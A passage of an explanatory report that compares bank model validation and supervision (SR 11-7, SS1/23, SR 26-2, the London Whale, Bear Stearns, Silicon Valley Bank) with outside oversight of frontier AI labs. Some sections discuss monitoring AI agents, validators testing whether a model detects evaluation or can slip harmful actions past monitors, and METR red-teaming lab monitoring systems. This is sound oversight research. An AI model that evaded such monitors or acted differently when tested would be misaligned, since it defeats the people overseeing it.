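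SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the bank approved the model. It warned that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk" and recommended the comparison of old and new models that the group skipped. JPMorgan's validators had organisational independence and had spotted a serious weakness, but they lacked influence or the willingness to use it. They could have insisted that the bank keep using the old VaR for its limits until the office had automated the new model. Instead, the office got to use the new model immediately and had little reason to finish automating it.

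### The UK's version

The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and covers all the models they use for business decisions, not just the capital models.

The British definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so a language model that summarises a loan application could count. Under SR 11-7, its output would have to be a number. The PRA also makes responsibility more personal by requiring a named senior manager to answer for the whole system of model risk management. Validators must be able to take concerns to the board and, in firms covered by the statement, must have separate reporting lines from the people who develop and own models. In its inventory, a firm must compare each model's intended use with its actual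 use.

Better rules haven't guaranteed good records. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with banks, described firms whose policies rated every AI model as at least medium complexity but whose inventories listed some as low. The PRA also thought six-monthly checks might be too infrequent for an AI model that adjusts itself to new data. It told banks to track small changes because changes that are immaterial alone can add up to a material one. Banks might also need a pre-approved fallback model and, in extreme cases, a kill switch.

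### The American retreat of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and all three parts of validation, but gives much less detail on how to carry them out.

| | US, 2011 | UK, 2023 | US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Methods that produce quantitative estimates | Methods with quantitative or qualitative output | Complex methods that produce quantitative estimates; not simple spreadsheet arithmetic, generative AI or agentic AI |
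| Inventory | Banks should keep one for the whole firm | The same, with intended and actual use | Described as common industry practice |
| Review after approval | At least once a year | Depends on the model's importance and complexity | Depends on the model |
| Validators' independence | Supported by reporting lines and pay, judged by results | Separate reporting lines | Enough to stay objective |
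| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with other controls | Temporary exceptions, reported to senior managers | Possible for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |

The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new text also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

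Regulators had reasonable grounds for a change. Industry feedback and the OCC's comments suggested that examiners and banks were treating SR 11-7 as a more rigid set of requirements than it was meant to be, especially at small banks. A local bank with a few simple models gains little from the procedures that a bank the size of JPMorgan needs.

But the changes also affect JPMorgan. Its VaR model would still count as a model, and the bank is far above the threshold. Orrick notes that the new guidance no longer discusses comparing old and new models against actual results, or checking the computer code. It also says less about validators' authority to challenge developers. Each of these three either went wrong in 2012 or might have helped. An office that has exceeded its risk limit can also easily claim an urgent business need.

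SR 26-2 says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises it. The London Whale case partly supports this, since a separate review group did not review the model rigorously. But the task force's evidence suggests that pressure from the business made the group less rigorous. Separate reporting lines and formal authority are supposed to help validators resist that pressure, so weakening them seems the wrong response.

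#### Generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from its guidance because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must choose suitable controls for these models under their general risk management. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), promised a request for information about how banks use them.

At roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) summarised, several bankers said traditional validation suits complex AI poorly because it relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which they no longer considered practical. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

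Under SR 11-7, a bank that could not fully validate a model was to document the gap, tell senior managers and use other controls to compensate. The guidance also treated greater complexity and uncertainty as reasons for more caution. The novelty of generative AI is a good reason to write different guidance for it, but not to go without guidance.

Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had since published guidance for examiners inspecting a bank's AI, with questions and risk tiers. A week later, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) contrasted the federal agencies' approach with that of state attorneys general, who wanted Congress to do the opposite.

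The OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners, on 4 November. The title uses the administration's new name for AI. Under the framework, examiners consider what could happen if an AI agent fails, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Agents that could do more damage may need more independent validation. But the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

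### Validation inside an AI lab

None of this guidance applies to AI labs, but a lab could use much of the method. The easiest thing to validate would be the lab's assessment of a model's risk. For example, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Mythos Preview as "very low" based on tests, monitoring and assumptions. People who had no part in the rating could check each of these.

#### An inventory

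The lab would need to list every model its staff use, along with each model's version, safeguards, permissions and users. A "helpful-only" version and a model that can launch training runs without an engineer's approval would each need their own entry. The lab should also record which models have written code or training data for later ones, so that it can trace the effects of any fault it discovers.

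Comparing intended with actual use, as the PRA requires, could have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month filter failure, in which a flag meant for internal use was active on contractor platforms. But if the engineers had filled in the inventory from memory, they would probably have repeated their mistake. Somebody would have had to check the inventory against the actual systems, and the missing logs would have been a clue.

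#### A team that can reject the assessment

Validators would ask whether the evidence supports the lab's conclusion. They might repeat important tests, look for signs that the model detected it was being tested, and try to get a harmful action past the monitoring. They would also compare earlier assessments with later events. When a lab raises a risk rating, as Anthropic did in August, validators should work out which earlier assumptions were wrong and whether the new assessment still relies on them.

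Rejecting an assessment has to have consequences, or the lab will repeat JPMorgan's mistake. For example, a model could keep its existing permissions but receive no new ones until the team accepts a revised assessment. Any exception the lab makes should expire on a fixed date.

Validators also have to work quickly, because a lab may announce a model only weeks after staff start using it. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed behaviours that staff later discovered by using the model. A longer review might have found some of them, but validation also needs to continue after a model goes into use.

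#### An audit function

Internal auditors would check the validators and the rest of the lab's controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish three levels at which they could work:

- Model-level audits examine what a model can do and whether the lab's tests of it are valid. They address the danger most directly, but need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest.
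- System-level audits check access controls, logging, monitoring and the security of the model's weights. They stay useful for longer, but can't tell how dangerous the model is.
- Governance-level audits look at who makes decisions and whether warnings reach them. They are the cheapest and go out of date slowest, but a company can have sound procedures on paper and still be unsafe.

Gomez and colleagues illustrate the last problem with the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented policies for handling risks but left known security holes open until hackers used them in 2017. Auditors can avoid being fooled this way by interviewing staff, reading incident records and watching how people work. If they see only policies and organisation charts, they can judge what the company intends to do but not whether it does it.

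A system-level audit would suit the filter failure best, because it tests whether logs capture what they should. But high-risk areas usually get an audit only once a year, so an eleven-month fault could begin and end between two audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Automated checks that run continuously would catch a missing log sooner, but somebody would then have to check the automated system.

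Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company and bringing in outside specialists for particular audits. This limits how many outsiders see sensitive material such as model weights, and makes the work more credible than if an entirely internal team did it. Auditors who come from the lab's technical teams need a cooling-off period before they examine controls they helped design.

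The EU's Code of Practice already calls for companies to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that they manage systemic risk adequately, but it doesn't require an internal audit function. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks on AI developers went beyond particular models and security certificates to cover the company's governance. External checks mostly didn't cover the risks of internal use before release.

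### Can the validators say no?

Frontier labs employ many people competent to challenge a risk assessment. Giving them the incentive and influence to do so is harder, because the model under review may be the company's most useful research tool.

At JPMorgan, rejecting the new VaR model would have forced one office to sell positions or ask for a higher limit. Inside an AI lab, rejecting an assessment could slow down engineers across the company and work on the next model, so nearly every manager who might support the validators would have a reason to want the assessment accepted. The validators may also depend on the model for their own work, and if they own company shares, they gain from faster progress.

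The board is supposed to provide support that doesn't depend on management. But Gomez and colleagues note an earlier concern that auditors would struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. A director who thinks a rival is about to overtake the company may also be reluctant to take a model away from its researchers.

Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview and its postponement of a release in November are some evidence that labs will accept a delay for safety. But the review caused a one-day delay, and the postponement applied to customers. Neither shows that the company would withdraw a model its researchers already relied on.

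Validators would have a better chance if they could ask for something less drastic. They could ask the lab to remove a model's permission to launch training runs but let it keep suggesting code for engineers to approve. Or they could ask it to send staff back to the last model that passed validation, similar to the fallback models the PRA recommends. Going back from Model 2 to Mythos 5, for example, would lower the score on Anthropic's test of research and engineering problems by about a fifth, which is a real loss but would hardly stop the research. The lab would still have to deal with any faulty code the newer model had already written.

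Restrictions like these would work best if they took effect automatically when validators rejected an assessment, so that a manager had to justify lifting them. Without such a rule, a validation team could probably get a test repeated or a monitor repaired, but it might not be able to take a heavily used model away from the researchers.

SR 11-7's test of influence would help show whether a lab's validation team had any real power. The lab could record every restriction its validators requested, what managers did about it, and how long the model stayed in use in the meantime. The outside auditors that six companies have promised to hire by the end of December could ask for that record. If a team had reviewed a year's worth of new models without restricting any of them, the auditors should check whether it had ever requested a restriction.

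## What can a resident bank examiner see and compel, and why was it not enough?

Bank supervisors rely partly on a bank's own validators. At the largest American banks, they also keep resident examiners, who work continuously at one bank and can look into almost anything it does. Some of the institutions these examiners watched still collapsed or took reckless risks.

An examiner can miss a problem, notice it but misjudge how serious it is, or understand it and still not act. Better access helps only with problems the examiner has missed. In the best-documented American cases, supervisors had usually noticed much of what was wrong.

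### Access to everything

Federal law lets national bank examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and take evidence under oath (GovInfo). These powers extend to a bank's affiliates and their officers, directors, employees and agents (Federal Reserve). Examiners from the FDIC, which insures deposits, have similar powers over any insured bank. The law also provides for subpoenas and annual on-site examinations (US Code, via CustomsMobile).

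An examiner doesn't need the bank's consent, unlike the evaluators now embedded in some AI labs, who need the lab's. The examiner also doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing or wait for the bank to launch a product.

In most American courts, a company that shows its lawyers' confidential advice to a government agency can no longer withhold it from anyone else, including people who are suing the company. The law firm K&L Gates cites an appeals court ruling that joined this majority view. Congress made an exception for bank supervisors, so a bank that gives them privileged documents keeps its privilege against everyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that banks would otherwise have to choose between answering their regulators and protecting their legal advice. According to an article on JD Supra, bank regulators can even fully interview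 a bank's in-house lawyers, while privilege usually limits such interviews in other federal investigations.

But a rule that makes it safe for a bank to share documents doesn't necessarily oblige the bank to share them. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that courts value the privilege too highly for a general power to examine banks to displace it. A bank may still share privileged documents because it will deal with the same examiners for years. An AI lab that showed its lawyers' advice to an outside evaluator would normally have no comparable rule to protect it.

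### What secrecy buys, and what it hides

Supervisors keep most of what they learn secret. A federal criminal law, *18 USC 1906* (OpenJurist), bars examiners from revealing borrowers' names or collateral to outsiders without permission. A bank's ratings and its examiners' findings are also confidential, and even the bank may not publish them. In a lawsuit, supervisors can usually withhold their opinions and recommendations under the bank examination privilege.

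Secrecy makes banks more willing to share information with examiners, because a manager can admit to a weak control or a doubtful loan without the public finding out. Publishing a poor rating could also frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, and so cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent.

However, secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing whether supervisors are doing their job. If examiners stop pursuing a serious problem and the bank survives, the public probably never finds out. The Federal Reserve (2023) released a lot of normally confidential material about Silicon Valley Bank, but only because the bank had failed. Secrecy also skews the evidence against supervisors, because cases in which a private warning worked mostly remain confidential.

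### From a private letter to a public order

Examiners usually start with a private request and can escalate if the bank doesn't respond.

| Step | What it does | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | Tells the bank to fix a problem within a reasonable time | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | Does the same for a more urgent problem | No |
| Lower rating | Can restrict the bank's expansion and raise its costs | No |
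| Memorandum of understanding | Records the bank's promises in an informal agreement | Normally no |
| Written agreement or cease-and-desist order | Binds the bank legally, with penalties for breaking it | Normally yes |
| Fines, removal of managers, loss of deposit insurance | Punishes the bank or its managers, or effectively ends its business | Normally yes |

Most supervision happens through the private steps. A bank doesn't break the law merely by being slow to fix a "matter requiring attention", so a letter citing one works mainly because the bank expects harsher action if it delays.

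The national bank statute also allows the Comptroller of the Currency to publish a bank's examination report if the bank hasn't followed the recommendations within 120 days. The Comptroller has to give the bank 90 days' notice first. Publication might embarrass a stubborn bank, but it would be far too slow in a bank run.

### The SEC and the investment banks

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, tried supervision with much weaker powers. In 2004 it created a voluntary programme for investment banks. The programme covered each bank's entire group, including parts that no regulator had supervised. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined with the SEC as their main supervisor. In return, they could use their own models to calculate the capital of their brokerage businesses, and they also needed a group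 supervisor to avoid restrictions in the European Union.

After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the SEC's inspector general audited the programme in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). About 13 people monitored the firms, three to a firm, mostly through meetings and the firms' own filings. Another seven were responsible for inspections, and their office had no head. In the 18 months after the SEC moved inspections to the division running the programme, the division didn't finish any.

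The SEC was supposed to inspect each firm before letting it use its own models, but it approved four of the five before completing their inspections. Bear Stearns hadn't kept its internal auditors' working papers, and SEC staff agreed that this had to be resolved before approval. The SEC then approved Bear Stearns before sending it the letter listing the inspection's findings, and never verified that the firm had fixed the problem. It didn't inspect the whole firm again before the collapse.

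Even with so few people, the SEC learned a lot. Its staff knew that Bear Stearns had exceeded its own limits on mortgage securities and had borrowed heavily. Its risk managers were short of staff, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages, and sat so close to the traders that their independence was doubtful. The firm had also been unable or unwilling to update its models as conditions changed. But the SEC didn't make Bear Stearns reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing.

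The inspector general did not claim that these failings caused the collapse. Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements, so supervisors would have had to demand more than the rules required to prevent it. But a firm that objected could leave the programme, and SEC staff acknowledged that this made it harder to impose tougher requirements.

On 26 September 2008, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. By then Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the other two firms were moving to Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC division that ran the programme accepted most of the inspector general's recommendations but rejected three, including one to complete every inspection before approving any more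 firms.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Cox was right about the programme's legal weakness, but compulsory supervision also had problems. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) had real powers over the large banks in its district and had its own staff working inside them. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had done so little before the financial crisis.

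Beim had unrestricted access, according to Common Dreams (2014), and wrote a 27-page report. It found that managers sought consensus and sent findings through so many layers of review that the reviews weakened them. Examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting their superiors. Some people at the New York Fed believed that supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and hadn't followed up forcefully on what they found.

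Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Resident examiners are particularly exposed to it because they depend on the bank's staff for information, see them every day, and may want to work there later. One supervisor told Beim's team that capture set in "within three weeks on the job" (quoted in CU Times, 2014). Since 2005, federal law has made senior examiners wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a job at a bank they supervised, but this doesn't affect their daily contact with the bank's staff.

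Beim's evidence came largely from interviews with people looking back on the financial crisis. It is good evidence of how the New York Fed made decisions, but not of how much difference bolder examiners would have made.

#### The Segarra dispute

Carmen Segarra was a New York Fed examiner at Goldman Sachs until the Fed fired her in 2012. She sued, claiming that the New York Fed had not changed and had fired her for behaving as Beim had recommended. She had secretly recorded meetings, and in 2014 the news organisations ProPublica and NPR argued that the recordings supported her account.

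The New York Fed strongly denied that its culture was unchanged, and said it based employment decisions on performance. A judge dismissed Segarra's suit in 2014, ruling that the whistleblower statute didn't protect her because the supervisory guidance at issue wasn't a law or regulation. The ruling didn't settle who was right about Goldman Sachs or the firing. The recordings are good evidence of what people said in some meetings, but Segarra chose which meetings to record.

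Other former employees also complained. The opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing later that year (*Senate Hearing 113-570*) said their reports suggested "business as usual" at the New York Fed. These complaints were about supervision after the 2010 reforms, which had given the Federal Reserve more power. In the London Whale case, too, the OCC received notice of JPMorgan's new risk model and didn't follow up.

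### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mainly served technology companies and their investors. Its parent group's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, describes how the bank invested much of the new money in long-term securities while interest rates were low. When rates rose, the securities lost value. Most of SVB's deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

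On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it was selling securities and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after. California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, part of its review of the failure.

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had issued 54 findings against the bank since 2019, and 31 were still open when it failed. The Federal Reserve's published list divides roughly as follows.

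| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Technology, data security and outside suppliers | 15 |
| Liquidity, or whether the bank could pay out cash when customers wanted it | 6 |
| The board, risk management and internal audit | 3 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Trust services | 1 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |

The single finding on interest-rate risk dates from November 2022, less than four months before the failure.

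#### How a breach disappeared

SVB measured its interest-rate risk in two main ways. It estimated how its income would change over the next year or so. It also estimated its economic value of equity, which is the long-term value of its assets minus its liabilities, and how far that value would fall if rates rose. SVB exceeded its own limits on economic value of equity for most of the time from September 2020 to October 2022.

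The result depends heavily on how long the bank assumes customers will keep their deposits there. Low-interest deposits are worth more to a bank when market rates are high, and they partly offset the losses on its securities for as long as the deposits stay.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of deposits, so its equity is $10 billion. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, its assets lose 4% of their value. The bank's own limit is a 15% fall in equity.

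| | Deposits last about two years | Deposits last about three years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on assets | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Offset from deposits | $1.8 billion (2%) | $2.7 billion (3%) |
| Fall in equity | $2.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| As a share of equity | 22% | 13% |
| Within the 15% limit? | No | Yes |

The bank has met its limit by changing one assumption. It still owns the same securities and has the same customers.

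SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022, based on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another part of the review, called the change poorly supported and found that "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet". So many of the bank's deposits were new that it had little relevant history, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise. That spring and summer SVB also removed the hedges that protected its income against rising rates. The measure soon exceeded its limit again.

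SVB discussed the change with its supervisors in January 2022, and in April it showed them a list of basic weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk. The supervisors recorded no concerns at the time and didn't change their plans. Examiners had also seen the limit breaches in 2020 and 2021, and one had proposed an advisory, a mild form of criticism, about the bank's failure to deal with them.

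SVB's own controls were little help. It did not backtest its interest-rate models, and the group that should have challenged the models acted more as a partner to the business. Its internal auditors found wrong data inputs and weak control of the models, but lacked the standing to get these problems fixed.

#### What they missed, misjudged and let go

Until 2021 SVB belonged to the Federal Reserve's programme for regional banks, where supervision was light. A single examiner reviewed interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio in two to three weeks, sometimes along with liquidity and model risk. Examiners in that programme rated SVB's liquidity "strong". In August 2021 a better-staffed team began a proper examination of liquidity and found basic weaknesses in everything it reviewed. The earlier examiners had access to the same bank but not enough time or expertise to examine it properly.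 The Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%.

The new team misjudged how urgent the problems were. In May 2022 it told the bank that its board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective. But in August the team and its superiors agreed that the bank's safety wasn't under threat because its financial results were still satisfactory. They planned an examination of interest-rate risk but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 to make time for work on liquidity and governance.

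Supervisors also held back when they could have acted. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it. A new supervisory team saw weak governance late that year but was reluctant to lower a rating that its predecessors had confirmed months before. SVB had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022, and supervisors decided not to cite this as a violation because the bank was looking for one. That November they planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but SVB failed before they sent the letter.

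Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them, although no formal policy required this. The Federal Reserve's internal checks did not reveal the problem either, since officials in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "strong" for 2022.

#### Competing explanations

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the 2023 review. It put most of the blame on SVB's managers, but also criticised the supervisors, as well as the looser rules and softer approach the Federal Reserve had adopted from 2018.

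Written testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that supervision had drifted towards "examination-as-management consulting" and that examiners needed to focus on core financial risks, not just be tougher. The open findings partly support this, since about half concerned technology, data or suppliers and only one concerned interest rates. But another nine concerned liquidity and governance, both central to the failure, and supervisors failed to make the bank fix those weaknesses in time.

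Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's old position, commissioned a further review from the firm Starling. She announced its first results on 18 September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026). Supervisors had known about SVB's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (EconoTimes, 2026). That would be by June 2022, shortly after they criticised the board. The review also found deep cultural failures in the Federal Reserve's supervision, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026).

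These results are less independent than they look. The preliminary report reassessed three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026). In June, Campbell's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (2026) had reported doubts about whether the inquiry would be free of politics. Both sides also have records to defend, since Barr was in charge of supervision for the bank's last eight months and Bowman had voted for the looser rules in 2019. Bowman is now restructuring supervision and cited the new review in testimony published on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

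The reviews agree that supervisors knew about serious weaknesses and moved too slowly. This problem was already known. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, points out that the 2023 review itself cites Beim's report and a 2011 finding that examiners had seen risks before the financial crisis but acted late. It is less certain that faster action would have saved SVB. A binding order in mid-2022 might have made the bank raise capital while investors still trusted it, but it might also have started the run earlier.

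### Two examiners, one bank

Case studies can't show how much depends on the examiner, because nobody knows what another examiner would have done at the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank under the same rating system. This comparison is possible because many state-chartered American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining the bank on a schedule set in advance.

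Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners reversed some of these downgrades at the next examination. When federal examiners were in charge, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Federal and state examiners took turns on a schedule, so changes in the banks' condition are unlikely to explain the pattern.

Banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with their federal counterparts. This suggests that at least some of the leniency was a mistake, though a tougher grade isn't necessarily more accurate.

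Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the suspicion that lenient examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, where a strict rating might reduce lending, and some state agencies had fewer resources. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by three of the same economists, followed regulators' careers and found that more of them moved into the private sector when enforcement was intense. That fits better with banks hiring people who understand strict rules than with banks rewarding leniency.

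Most of the banks in the study of alternating examiners were much smaller than those with resident examiners, and neither study rules out the subtler deference that Beim described. Still, the results suggest that banning examiners from taking jobs at supervised banks would remove only part of the problem. Alternating between two supervisors with different loyalties might do more, because each would see what the other had let pass.

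### Evidence that supervision works

More supervision seems to make banks safer. This is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest banks, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's division into twelve districts. The largest banks in each district get extra attention from supervisors, even compared with banks of the same size elsewhere. A medium-sized bank can be among the largest in one district when it would not be in another. They matched such banks and found that those with more attention had less risky loans, more stable results and smaller losses of performance in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less.

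In 1983 the regional office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost many of its staff, so examinations became much less frequent. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the institutions under that office then took more risk and grew faster than similar ones elsewhere. More of them later failed, and at greater cost. The region also suffered an oil slump, which makes the failure figures harder to interpret than the risk-taking figures.

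Both studies measure the effect of more supervision across many banks, so individual banks could still fail badly. They also suggest that examiners can change a bank's behaviour without often using their strongest powers. A bank that expects examiners to check its work may be more careful even before they send it a letter.

### Taking away the choice

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors often let insolvent institutions stay open. In 1991 Congress passed a law to make supervisors act sooner, which left them much less room to wait. They must impose restrictions when a bank's capital falls below set levels, and if its capital is almost gone, they must normally close it or put it under outside control within 90 days.

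The law did nothing to prevent SVB's failure. Accounting rules let the bank leave out most of the losses on securities it said it would hold until they matured, so its official capital ratios looked healthy until the end. A mandatory trigger can overcome a supervisor's reluctance to act only if the number that sets it off reflects the danger.

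## What have evaluators inside AI labs been able to see and publish?

No public supervisor keeps examiners inside an AI lab. But in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. These evaluators have seen data that the public hasn't, and have openly criticised the companies. But they see only what the company agrees to show them, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the most important report so far.

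Much of the published work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to measure and charge for AI use.

### Short visits and document reviews

METR started with smaller jobs. According to *Updates*, METR's dated list of publications, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The results, published in March 2026, included several new vulnerabilities. The exercise tested one of the assumptions behind Anthropic's reassurances about sabotage.

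A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. They tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and also found new vulnerabilities, which they reported in October. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A bank examiner, by contrast, could return to check such repairs without an invitation.

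METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how the company framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, it had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on this evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field, suggested the model wasn't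 capable enough.

METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make to the report. An appendix explained the differences between the two reviews, so readers could see what the company had first got wrong. METR seems to have had some of the influence that bank regulators expect a validator to have.

### What Anthropic agreed to in October

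In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent.

Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. The main terms, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), are:

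- Six METR employees have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices.
- Their access to internal tools is about the same as that of the staff who assess risk for Anthropic itself.
- METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions, but only of information in categories defined beforehand. It decides what falls into those categories.

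The last term leaves Anthropic with a good deal of control, because a narrow category can become wide if the company interprets it generously.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gives evaluators access to this material so they can tell the public what they conclude from it. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

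Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said on the day of the announcement that credible evaluations require expertise and consistent methods as well as access, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. Solaiman added that better software around a weaker model can let it outperform a stronger one. This is a good reason to evaluate models inside the lab, where they may have tools and permissions that customers never get.

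### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

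Four organisations with different specialities might notice more than a single organisation would. But an assessor with a fixed scope may not be able to follow a problem outside that scope. For example, Anthropic's eleven-month filter failure was on platforms for outside contractors. An assessor assigned to review only the monitoring of AI agents would have had no reason to look there.

A request to delay publication also matters more at an AI lab than at most companies. The October report on OpenAI's monitoring appeared three months after the last date it covered, and a lab can start using a new model in that time. OpenAI can't require a delay, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse a request for one.

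### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest project inside a lab ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the increase came from AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project, and they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

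Anthropic shared more than METR had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". It included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- figures on computing power for each kind of training
- measures of progress in pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and in reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards
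- Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work
- forecasts of how a future model would perform

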